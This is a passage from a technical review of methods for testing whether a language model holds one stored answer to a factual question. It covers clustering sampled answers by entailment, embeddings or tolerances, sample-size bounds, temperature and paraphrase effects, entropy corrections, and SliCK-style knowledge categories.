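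Abdaljalil and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.95 after trying values from 0.70 upwards. Error detection improved up to 0.95 and then got worse. The two cut-offs are not directly comparable because the studies used different embedding models. Abdaljalil and colleagues also attached the question to every answer, which probably makes the answers look more alike. A cut-off chosen for one setup may be far too strict or too loose for another.

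A cut-off that works well for detecting errors may not work well for recognising answers that state the same fact. With Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, Abdaljalil and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.821 for their embedding-based method, compared with 0.763 for semantic entropy. But they also used embeddings to grade the replies, accepting a reply only if its similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.95. Correct replies with unusual wording could fail this test and also end up in separate clusters, which would make the method look better at predicting errors. The higher AUROC is therefore only weak evidence that the clusters were right.

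Matching answers by a similarity cut-off is also not transitive, because two answers can each match a third without matching each other. If each has a similarity of 0.75 to the third, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2 × 0.75² − 1, or about 0.13. With a cut-off of 0.95 the minimum is about 0.81, so a strict cut-off limits the problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues merge clusters by the average similarity between their members, so a single intermediate answer cannot easily join two unrelated groups. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, instead build each cluster around one of the sampled answers and choose the number of clusters by how compact and well separated they are. They report only a limited loss in performance compared with entailment, and the clusters are easier to inspect.

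The main weakness of embeddings, which Li and Du warn about, is that they can rate factually inconsistent statements as similar. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1932" differ by one digit, and a cut-off loose enough to accept paraphrases might count them as the same answer. This would hide the kind of conflict that someone testing for a unique fact wants to find.

### Numerical tolerances and language-model judges

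Numerical answers can be compared using an explicit tolerance. In *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, Singha (2025) extracted the company, attribute and value from each answer about a financial document. Singha clustered answers together if these facts matched, with numbers allowed to differ by up to 1%. The false figures Singha planted in the test answers were off by 10% to 50%, so a 1% tolerance would not treat them as matching the correct figures.

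A percentage tolerance is unsuitable for years. One percent of 1931 is about 19 years, so a one percent tolerance would put 1931 and 1950 in the same cluster. Years and codes need an exact match, while estimates of a population or a distance can have a tolerance that reflects the precision of the available measurements.

An experimenter can instruct a general-purpose language model to group answers by a rule that suits the question, such as merging a year with a full date in one test and separating them in another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 replies to each question and had a language model group the equivalent ones. In their main experiments, the same model wrote the answers and grouped them, so a model that confuses two people might also accept their names as equivalent.

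The experimenter must also decide how to count refusals. Matta and colleagues exclude them before computing the share of samples that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, they assigned the maximum uncertainty if more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear". Suppose that 12 of 16 replies are "unknown" and the other four all give 1931. The first rule gives 100% agreement, and the second gives the maximum uncertainty. For a test of stored knowledge, reporting the number of refusals separately is better, because four matching answers out of four are much weaker evidence than 16 out of 16.

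### Graded similarity without clusters

Some methods avoid deciding whether two answers are the same. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, compute the similarity of every pair of sampled answers and arrange the results in a matrix. They scale the matrix so that its eigenvalues, λ, add up to 1. Large eigenvalues correspond to the main directions in which the answers lie, and the von Neumann entropy measures how evenly the total is spread among them:

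H = −Σ λ ln λ

In the BSkyB example, six answers are full dates and four are bare years. Suppose that answers of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and that a full date and a bare year have a similarity of 0.8. The matrix then has two nonzero eigenvalues, about 0.90 and 0.10, and the entropy is 0.32 nats. This lies between the zero we get by merging the two kinds of answer (a similarity of 1) and the 0.67 we get by splitting them (a similarity of 0).

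An intermediate value seems reasonable for answers that partly agree, but six answers of "KRAS G12C" and four of "KRAS G12D" would also score 0.32 if their embeddings had a similarity of 0.8, even though the two answers contradict each other. Li and Du try to prevent this by multiplying the square root of the embedding similarity by the square root of a score for entailment in both directions. A pair with an embedding similarity of 0.9 and an entailment score of 0.1 then receives only 0.3. They also let an answer belong partly to several groups, which suits an answer that gives only a year when two rival dates fall in that year.

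Graded scores are useful for ranking answers by their risk of error, but less so for deciding whether a model has one stored answer, because they don't group answers into clusters. Without clusters, there is no count or majority share to report.

### How often do automatic judges agree with people?

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment method against hand labels for 300 generated answers. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, but errors accumulate because each question requires many comparisons. If ten answers all mean the same and each of the nine comparisons has an independent 92.7% chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is 0.927⁹, or about 51%. Nearly half of such questions would therefore appear to have more than one answer. The real rate is probably lower for short answers, because many samples have identical wording and errors are not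 independent. Still, these errors may partly explain why Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 clusters on questions that the model answered correctly.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured how often each of several methods agreed with one human annotator about whether two replies gave the same answer. They collected 100 replies from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions that have more than one right answer.

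| Method | Replies with several meanings | Replies with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Entailment by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, cut-off equivalent to 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, cut-off equivalent to 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, no fixed cut-off (HDBSCAN) | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The last column is the most relevant to a test for a unique fact. The annotator had put all the replies in one group, so every disagreement was a false split. GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated 20% of pairs on average. Splitting 100 equivalent replies into clusters of 89 and 11 would produce the same rate and give an entropy of about 0.35 nats instead of the correct value of zero. DeBERTa separated 11% of pairs. It did not see the question, but that probably mattered less here because the replies were full sentences. These figures come from a single annotator,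 so they do not show how often two people would have disagreed.

False splits make a model appear to have competing answers, or no stored answer, when it has only varied its wording. They also bias experiments that keep only the questions with consistent answers. Such experiments will tend to keep questions about years and drop questions about institutions with long names, even if the model has stored both kinds of fact equally well.

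False mergers hide real differences between answers. If a method merges six answers of "KRAS G12C" with four of "KRAS G12D", the entropy falls from 0.67 nats to zero, and an experimenter would conclude that the model has one answer. This mistake is harder to notice than a false split, because people tend to inspect the questions where answers seem to disagree. A sensible check is to cluster the answers twice, with a strict rule and a loose one, and read the samples for any question where the results differ.

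### Restricting answers to one name for each thing

El Hamdani and colleagues tried to prevent differences in wording. In their method, retrieval-constrained decoding, the model can only produce names from a list that contains one standard name for each entity. At each step, the program blocks every token that does not continue a name on the list. Two answers that refer to the same entity are therefore identical strings, so exact matching is enough to compare them.

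El Hamdani and colleagues tested this on YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions about 50 types of fact from the YAGO knowledge base. The questions ask about entities such as people, places and organisations, but not dates or numbers. Restricting Llama-3.1-70B in this way raised its F1 from 32.3% to 46.0%. They conclude that ordinary tests underestimate how much models know, because these tests reject correct answers with unexpected wording.

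The restriction standardises wording, but it also makes each question closer to a very long multiple-choice question. For each question, the program retrieved all the answers that YAGO records for that type of fact. A question about the language of a television series, for example, came with a list of languages, and the right answer was always on it.

In a further experiment, El Hamdani and colleagues replaced the separate lists with a single list of about 3.6 million entities. This list still standardised the names but gave far less help with the answer, which helps to distinguish the two effects.

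| Model | No restriction | One list of 3.6 million names | List for each type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |

For the 70B model, the large list accounts for 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained. The other 10.2 points appeared when the list contained only answers of the right type. For the 8B model, the large list accounts for 8.3 of the 12.2 points. Wording and format therefore seem to explain most of the smaller model's gain, but not most of the larger model's.

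This division is approximate. Even the large list prevents wrong answers that are not on it. It may also cause new errors, because a model that starts an answer in its usual wording can end up with the name of an unrelated entity that begins the same way. Such errors would make the effect of wording look smaller than it is.

The paper's examples also show a mixture of effects. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made from, the unrestricted model answered "marble" and the restricted one gave the more specific "Tuckahoe marble". When asked for the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the unrestricted model answered "Punjabi" and the restricted one correctly answered "Hindi". These answers conflict, so strict grading had not hidden a correct reply in that case.

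The gain from a short list could still reflect stored information. Someone who cannot recall a name may recognise it in a list, and a model may likewise have stored a fact that it does not produce without one. Guessing the most common answer for each type of fact would score only 5.1% on YAGO-QA, so this cannot explain the results as a whole. Guessing could explain more of the gain where there are few possible answers, as with singers' voice types in KAMEL, a second set of questions, where the F1 rose from zero to 45.3%.

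Restricting a model to a list of answers changes the distribution being sampled. Suppose a model gives "Hindi" a probability of 0.3 and "Punjabi" 0.2, and spreads the other 0.5 over replies that are not on the list. If the restriction rescales the first two to 0.6 and 0.4, the samples will agree more often than the model's free answers would. The restricted samples show which listed answer the model is most likely to give, but not how often it would give that answer without the restriction.

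### Grading at several levels of detail

Yona and colleagues accept answers at several levels of granularity. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of a man named Mark Bils, the samples included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. These count as three different answers, with an entropy of 1.10 nats, if we compare full dates, but as one correct answer, with an entropy of zero, if we compare only years.

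To measure how common this is, one study used a knowledge base and a language model to add less specific answers to 12,452 questions about people, places and works. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any of them. It also gets an informativeness score of exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the level of the answer it matches, counting from 1 for the most specific, and λ sets how quickly the score falls. If λ is 0.69, the three answers score about 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

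Accepting broader answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about 5 points when they answered in the usual way, because they nearly always gave specific answers, even when they were wrong. Yona and colleagues also sampled several replies and had a language model state what they had in common, or "I don't know" if they shared nothing meaningful. For Bils, the result should be "1958". With this method, accepting broader answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. For the medium-sized PaLM 2 model, the share of wrong answers fell from 50% to between 35% and 37%, and the share of correct but less specific answers rose from 5% to 20%.

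Embedding-style similarity would have barely distinguished correct but less specific answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues scored the larger model's ordinary replies with BLEURT, a trained measure of how close a text is to a reference. Replies that matched the most specific answer averaged 0.83, while correct but less specific replies averaged 0.28 and wrong replies averaged 0.26.

For a test of unique stored facts, the results suggest measuring agreement at each level of specificity and reporting the most specific level at which the answers agree. Very broad levels should be excluded, because almost any set of answers will agree at a sufficiently broad level. Yona and colleagues treat an answer as trivial if one could give it without knowing whom the question is about, such as "Earth" for a person's birthplace. Even among nontrivial answers, broader ones are easier to guess. A model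 could answer "Russia" for someone with a Russian-sounding name without having stored anything about that person, but is much less likely to guess the right city.

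## How many samples are needed, at what temperature and over how many wordings?

Suppose ten answers all give 1931 and the clustering is correct. The model may still give other years some of the time, and ten answers put only a loose limit on how often. The result also depends on the temperature and the wording of the question.

### What matching answers can rule out

Suppose a model answers "1931" with probability 1 − r and gives some other year with probability r. The chance that M independent samples all give 1931 is (1 − r)^M. For ten samples this chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.26. By the usual 95% standard, ten matching answers therefore rule out only values of r above 26%. The general upper bound is

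r = 1 − 0.05^(1/M)

which is close to 3/M when M is large. The table compares this bound with the chance that M samples miss a rival answer altogether.

| Samples | Upper bound on other answers if all samples match | Chance of missing a rival with probability 0.05 | Chance of missing a rival with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 55% |
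| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |

If a thousand questions each had a rival answer with probability 0.05, the rival would not appear in ten samples for about 600 of them. Calderon and colleagues drew eight samples for each question in their WikiProfile set. If all eight agree, the 95% upper bound on a rival's probability is 31%. KScope, described in the next section, uses 100 samples spread over 20 paraphrases.

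If nine of ten samples give 1931 instead of all ten, the upper bound on the probability of other answers rises from 26% to 39%. With 99 of 100, the bound is still below 5%.

No number of matching samples can show that rival answers have zero probability, and a model assigns some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens. Calling an answer unique therefore requires choosing a probability below which rivals are ignored. Ruling out rivals with a probability above 5% takes 59 matching samples, and lowering that threshold to 1% takes 299.

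Studies of error detection often recommend far fewer samples. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on closed-book questions. The AUROC barely changed. Calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, improved up to about ten samples and little after that. But these results are averages over many questions, where sampling errors partly cancel out, so they don't show that ten samples are enough to judge a single question.

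### Why entropy from counts is too low

Small samples also bias the entropy estimate downward. If a model answers 1931 with probability 0.95 and 1932 with probability 0.05, the true entropy is 0.20 nats. About 60% of ten-sample sets contain only 1931 and give an entropy of zero. The rest give 0.33 nats or more, but the average estimate is still only 0.15. The error can be much larger when a model has many possible answers. In the first section's example of a flat spread, three years had probabilities of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, and another 23 had 0.03 each. The entropy of that distribution is 3.12 nats, but ten samples can give at most 2.30, when all ten differ.

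McCabe and colleagues measured this bias on five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They used the probability-weighted semantic entropy of 100 samples as a stand-in for the true entropy, which they could not know. Entropy from ten samples was too low on average, and weighting the clusters by token probability did not remove the bias. They also give a simple model of how the bias arises. If a question has five possible answers with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the rarest is missing from about 40% of sets of ten samples.

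Their repair comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many species appear only once in a sample, there are probably more to find. With M answers in k clusters, of which f₁ contain a single answer, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/M

and the estimated total number of clusters is k/C. A second formula, by the statisticians Chao and Shen, uses the coverage to correct the entropy:

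H = −Σ C p ln(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)^M)

Multiplying each cluster's share p by C leaves some probability for answers that have not appeared. The denominator is the chance that a cluster of that size would appear at least once in M samples. Dividing by it gives rare clusters extra weight to account for similar ones that the sample missed. For ten answers split 6–3–1, this raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. The correction is larger for a 6–1–1–1–1 split because four of the five clusters contain a single answer. The entropy rises from 1.23 to 1.84 nats, and the estimated number of clusters rises from 5 to about 8.

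The Good–Turing estimate fails when every answer is different, because the coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with EigV, the graded cluster count that did well in the benchmarks of 2026. They correct the entropy using the larger of the two estimates, or EigV alone if all the answers differ. With ten samples, this hybrid was closer to the 100-sample reference than the plain count was for every combination of model and question set. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. The hybrid entropy also detected errors better than the other entropy estimates.

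The correction can overestimate entropy when a rare answer appears among the first few samples. Suppose a rival answer with probability 0.01 turns up once in ten samples. The true entropy is 0.06 nats, but the plain count gives 0.33 and the Chao–Shen formula gives 0.53. McCabe and colleagues found three such cases with Gemma-3-12B, where the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference value. False splits between clusters also raise the estimate, so correcting a sample that contains them can make the estimate worse.

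For a test of unique facts, the more serious limitation is that the Chao–Shen formula changes nothing when all the answers match. The formula extrapolates from rare answers in the sample, and in this case there are none. No cluster contains exactly one answer, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the entropy remains zero.

### Bayesian estimates and a flexible number of samples

A Bayesian estimate of entropy can stay above zero after unanimous answers, because it starts with a range of possible distributions and narrows it as samples come in. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of assigning probabilities to the possible divisions of a total, and average the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. If there are two possible answers and every division of probability between them is equally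 plausible at the start, the expected entropy is 0.25 nats after ten matching samples and 0.05 after a hundred. Unlike the sampling bound, these figures depend on the starting assumptions.

Ciosek and colleagues also estimate how many different meanings the answers to a question tend to have, using 200 training questions from each dataset, and they use the probabilities of the sampled wordings. If the model assigns "1931" a probability of 0.7 and "It opened in 1931" another 0.2, the cluster for 1931 has a probability of at least 0.9, so all other years together have at most 0.1.

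This limit is useful for judging uniqueness because it involves no sampling error. It works best with short answers, since long ones can express the same meaning in many wordings. It requires the probability of each full wording, without length normalisation, and the experimenter must count each wording only once. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that common programs report token probabilities at temperature 1 even when they sample at another temperature. The limit then applies to the distribution at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature.

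The Bayesian method also produces a variance, which measures how uncertain the entropy estimate still is. The program can keep sampling until the variance falls below a chosen level, so it draws more samples for harder questions. Ciosek and colleagues tested this on two Llama models and a Mistral model, using four datasets with 1,000 questions each and 100 stored answers per question. On average, their method needed 59% as many samples as the standard estimates to reach the same AUROC.

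With a fixed number of samples, the Bayesian estimate's advantage over plain counts was largest when there were few. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2, the Bayesian estimate had an AUROC of 0.768 with two samples, compared with 0.699 for plain counts. With five samples, the figures were 0.792 and 0.775. Even one sample can be informative, because if its answer has a probability near 1, all other answers together have a probability near 0.

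### What temperature does to the answers

Temperature changes the distribution from which samples are drawn. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes sampling at temperature τ as raising each token's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a model has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31.

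| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Chance that ten samples all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 84% |

At temperature 0.1, we should expect ten matching answers even from a model with two almost equally likely answers, so a match is very weak evidence that the model has only one. At temperature 1, the share of samples that give each answer estimates the model's own probability for it, so this is the natural setting for a test of uniqueness.

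The effect is less predictable for answers of several tokens, because the program applies the temperature to each token in turn. In the first section's example, "John" had probability 0.4, split evenly between "John Smith" and "John Brown", while "Mary Jones" had probability 0.35. At temperature 0.1, John Smith and John Brown each get about 39% and Mary Jones gets about 21%, although Mary Jones was the most likely full answer. Applying the same temperature to whole answers would give Mary Jones about 99%.

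*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows with a small artificial model that raising the temperature can lower the entropy of a two-token answer. This can happen when the most likely first token has several plausible continuations and another first token has only one. A higher temperature makes the other token more common, and answers that begin with it vary less.

Experiments differ on which temperature is best for detecting errors. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked best on TriviaQA at 0.5. Higher temperatures produced more varied answers, which reveal more of the alternatives, but the answers were also less accurate. In one comparison in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), however, semantic entropy's score rose steadily with temperature, from 0.548 at 0.3 to 0.773 at 1.4.

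Lamb and colleagues fitted one temperature for each model and dataset, using a separate set of questions with known answers, then drew ten samples per question. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.755 at temperature 1, 0.833 at 0.5 and 0.849 at the fitted temperature. On real Google searches the figures were 0.690, 0.749 and 0.758. The fitted temperature also did better than two more complex adjustments, one of which chose a different temperature for each token.

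A temperature that works for telling right answers from wrong ones may not work for finding rival answers. On questions the model usually gets right, lowering the temperature can keep a less likely rival out of the samples, which helps error detection but makes the samples unreliable for testing uniqueness. A lower temperature can also make wrong answers look more certain. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models produced more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

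### Cut-offs that remove rare answers

As the second section showed, nucleus and top-K sampling can both remove a rival answer completely. Taking more samples would not reveal a removed answer, so the bound from matching samples applies only to the answers that remain.

A low temperature can also make a cut-off remove answers it would otherwise keep. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a nucleus total of 0.9 keeps both answers at temperature 1. If the program first lowers the temperature to 0.1, the top answer's probability rises to 0.98 and the cut-off removes the other, which makes ten matching answers certain rather than likely. McCabe and colleagues used neither cut-off, and a test of uniqueness should do the same. The program's default settings are worth checking, since they may include a cut-off that the experimenter did not choose.

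### Asking in different words

Repeating one prompt shows how much the answers vary because of random token choices, but not whether they depend on the wording of the question. Ou and colleagues treat wording and token choice as separate sources of uncertainty, the first in the input and the second in decoding. Suppose a model always answers "1931" to "In what year did the bridge open?" and "1932" to "When was the bridge's opening year?" A hundred samples for either wording would all agree, but the model would not have one answer to the underlying question.

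If each wording has the same number of samples, the entropy of all the answers together divides into two parts:

pooled entropy = average entropy within wordings + disagreement between wordings

If a model always gives one year under one wording and a different year under another, pooling equal numbers of samples from each gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from the difference between wordings. A model that splits evenly between the two years under both wordings has the same pooled entropy, but all of it comes from variation within each wording. Reporting the two parts separately shows whether random sampling or wording causes the spread.

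Small samples can distort this division. Suppose a model splits evenly between two years whatever the wording, and we draw five samples for each of 20 wordings. The average entropy within wordings will be about 0.58 nats, because five samples often split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. The pooled entropy of all 100 answers will be close to 0.69. The difference of about 0.11 looks like an effect of wording, but it comes from the small samples.

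The earlier bound also applies to paraphrases if we treat them as random draws from the ways people might ask a question. When three paraphrases give the same answer as the original question, as many as 63% of other paraphrases could still give a different one. Sampling more answers to the same three paraphrases does not lower this limit.

Wording appears to affect a model's confidence in a fact. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, studied eight Falcon and Mistral-family models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They had a language model write ten paraphrases of each factual statement and kept those that passed a two-way entailment test, about eight per statement. A trained classifier then used each studied model's internal state to estimate the model's confidence that each version was true.

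Mahaut and colleagues measured confidence in paraphrased statements of the same fact. For many facts the score hardly changed between paraphrases. For many others it varied strongly, with standard deviations of up to 0.5, the value reached on a scale from 0 to 1 when half the paraphrases score 0 and the other half score 1. The study did not sample answers to questions, and a model's score for a statement could change without changing the answer it gives. The classifier that produces the score may also respond to wording in ways that have little to do with the stored fact.

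In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated three paraphrases of each question, drew eight answers to each paraphrase at temperature 0.8, and computed the entropy of all 24 answers together. They also improved the clustering by combining exact matches, embeddings and entailment, and then rechecking doubtful pairs. The table gives the AUROC for 500 questions from each dataset, asked without supporting passages.

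| Method | TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | SQuAD, Llama3-8B | SQuAD, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, original question | 0.828 | 0.817 | 0.766 | 0.669 |
| Paraphrases only | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Better clustering only | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.701 |
| Both | 0.871 | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.754 |

Paraphrasing alone helped slightly on TriviaQA and hurt on SQuAD, while better clustering helped in all four cases. With better clustering, paraphrasing made almost no difference for Llama3-8B but added about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B. This may be because reworded questions lead to more varied phrasing in the answers, which weaker clustering misclassifies as different meanings.

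Paraphrases can also change the question. Tong and colleagues accepted paraphrases whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.95 with that of the original, and those near the lower end may differ slightly in meaning. Replacing "in what year" with "when" could produce a full date instead of a year. For a test of uniqueness, someone should read the paraphrases and check that each has the same correct answer at the same level of detail.

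### Cost, and predicting the spread from one answer

Generating a hundred short answers takes much less compute than generating a hundred essays, but the total still matters when there are thousands of questions. Clustering adds to that total. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, although the shortcut described in the third section needs only 99 comparisons when all the answers match. Kuhn and colleagues found that clustering took little compute compared with generating the answers, because their entailment model was much smaller than the model under test.

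Experimenters can save samples by stopping early when the answers disagree. A model split 60–40 between two answers produces both after about three samples on average. Experimenters might then draw a few more to check that the second answer is not a clustering error, and use larger samples only for questions where the answers keep matching.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled repeatedly only to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers the network computes while processing text). They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state of a single greedy answer. Training requires no reference answers, because the labels describe only how much the model's own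 answers vary.

On short answers from four models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, the probes' AUROC for predicting high entropy ranged from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. The probes did almost as well using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had produced any answer. Some of the highest scores may come from probes recognising the type of question, since BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

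Kossen and colleagues also checked whether a probe follows changes in the model's uncertainty. They used a probe trained only on TriviaQA questions without passages, then gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy fell as well.

The probes detected wrong answers less well than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. On datasets outside their training data, they outperformed probes trained directly on correctness, by an average of about 0.08 AUROC for Llama 2 7B. But a probe predicts only whether the spread is high or low, not what the rival answers are or how probable each one is. Its training labels also come from ten samples, which often miss a rival answer that has a probability of 0.05. Probes are therefore better suited to choosing which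 questions need extra samples than to deciding whether a model has a single answer.

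## Where is the line drawn between a known, a contested and an absent fact?

After sampling and grouping the answers, an experimenter still needs a rule for deciding whether the fact is known, contested or absent. Suppose a model gives the right year in 60 of 100 samples and each of two wrong years in 20. Depending on the rule, the fact can count as well known or partly known, or the question can be left out. Most published rules count how often the answers are right, although uniqueness depends on how much the answers agree with each other.

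### Cut-offs on the share of correct answers

Kim and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They treated a fact as known if more than 70% of the answers (at least eight) were right, and as absent if none was. They left out questions with one to seven right answers, which kept the two groups well separated but removed most contested facts.

Ten answers separate the groups less sharply than the cut-offs suggest. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.2 will give no right answers in ten samples about 11% of the time, so the fact will count as absent. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.8 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.2 will exceed the 70% cut-off about 68% of the time, so the known group can include facts for which a competing answer also has substantial probability.

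Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, kept the facts that a model gets right only some of the time and divided them by how often it does. They asked a model about each fact using 21 templates, sampled ten answers per template at temperature 0.7, and sorted the facts into five levels by the share of correct answers: none, up to 25%, 25–50%, 50–75%, and more than 75%. For Llama 3 8B and about 76,000 facts about places, 24% of the facts were never answered correctly, 39% were answered correctly up to a quarter of the time, and only 10% reached the top level. A rule like Kim and colleagues' would leave out more than half of these facts.

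### SliCK: greedy answers first, samples second

SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) is the rule that Gekhman and colleagues devised for their study of fine-tuning. It uses few-shot prompts, which show the model some worked examples before the question. For instance, a question about one person's job follows four questions and answers about other people's jobs. The ten prompts mentioned in the first section each used different examples, and for every fact they produced ten greedy answers and 160 answers sampled at temperature 0.5.

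| Category | Greedy answers | Samples | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | Founder of Science of Mind: always Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | Capital of Toledo District: sometimes Punta Gorda (right), sometimes Belmopan | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | Scott McGrew's job: "journalist" only among the samples | 17% |
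| Unknown | None right | None right | Location of Benedict: Louisiana, Texas and others, never Hubbard County | 36% |

The sampled answers affect a fact's category only when every greedy answer is wrong. A fact is therefore HighlyKnown if the greedy answer is right under all ten prompts, no matter how many sampled answers are wrong.

One right answer in 160 samples keeps a fact out of the Unknown category. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the right answer on each sample has about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in 160. This matters most for questions with few plausible answers. Only 5% of questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of questions about where a person was born. The model may know more about countries, but they are also easier to guess.

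Gekhman and colleagues removed questions with more than one recorded answer and graded replies by exact match. Of the 100 non-matching replies they inspected, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the recorded answer.

### Fine-tuning as a check on the categories

Nobody has an independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues tested the categories by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on facts from one category at a time and measuring its accuracy on facts that were not in the training set. If the categories are meaningful, the model should still answer correctly on HighlyKnown test facts and fail on Unknown ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each test category at the point in training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked.

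| Facts used for fine-tuning | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |

Accuracy falls from left to right in every row, as expected. Even after much longer training, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown facts correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also sorted facts by the model's P(True) score for the reference answer. When both methods labelled the same share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of the facts that P(True) labelled unknown than of those in the Unknown category. Using fewer than ten prompts also put more answerable facts in the Unknown category.

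This is good evidence that SliCK predicts whether a model will give the right answer again. But a model could pass the check while giving a wrong answer in a third of its samples, so the result is not evidence that HighlyKnown facts have no rival answer. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model.

Surprisingly, training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts. Ye and colleagues found something similar with their five levels. Llama 3 8B averaged 57.5% accuracy after training on 1,920 facts it had previously got right 25–50% of the time, compared with 53.9% for facts from the top level and 45.5% for facts it had never got right. The middle group that Kim and colleagues left out therefore behaves differently from both extremes.

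### Later versions of SliCK

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) reduced SliCK to three categories, based on whether the model answers correctly on all, some or none of ten four-shot prompts. Of 21,036 facts, Llama 3.1 8B always got 2,732 right, sometimes got 3,931 right and never got the other 14,373 right. Without the 160 extra samples there is no WeaklyKnown category, and most facts that would belong to it probably end up as Unknown, so the two studies use "Unknown" for different things. Pletenev and colleagues also sorted the facts again after teaching the model new ones. In almost every experiment more facts had moved down a category than up, so a fact's category applies to one version of a model and may change with further training.

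In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) kept all four categories and used 20 prompts per question, each with three examples. They chose four types of fact that models often know, such as the country a place is in. Of these facts, 46.6% were HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown, 5.3% WeaklyKnown and 15.8% Unknown. Their main experiments used only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, but they also tracked the two categories in between.

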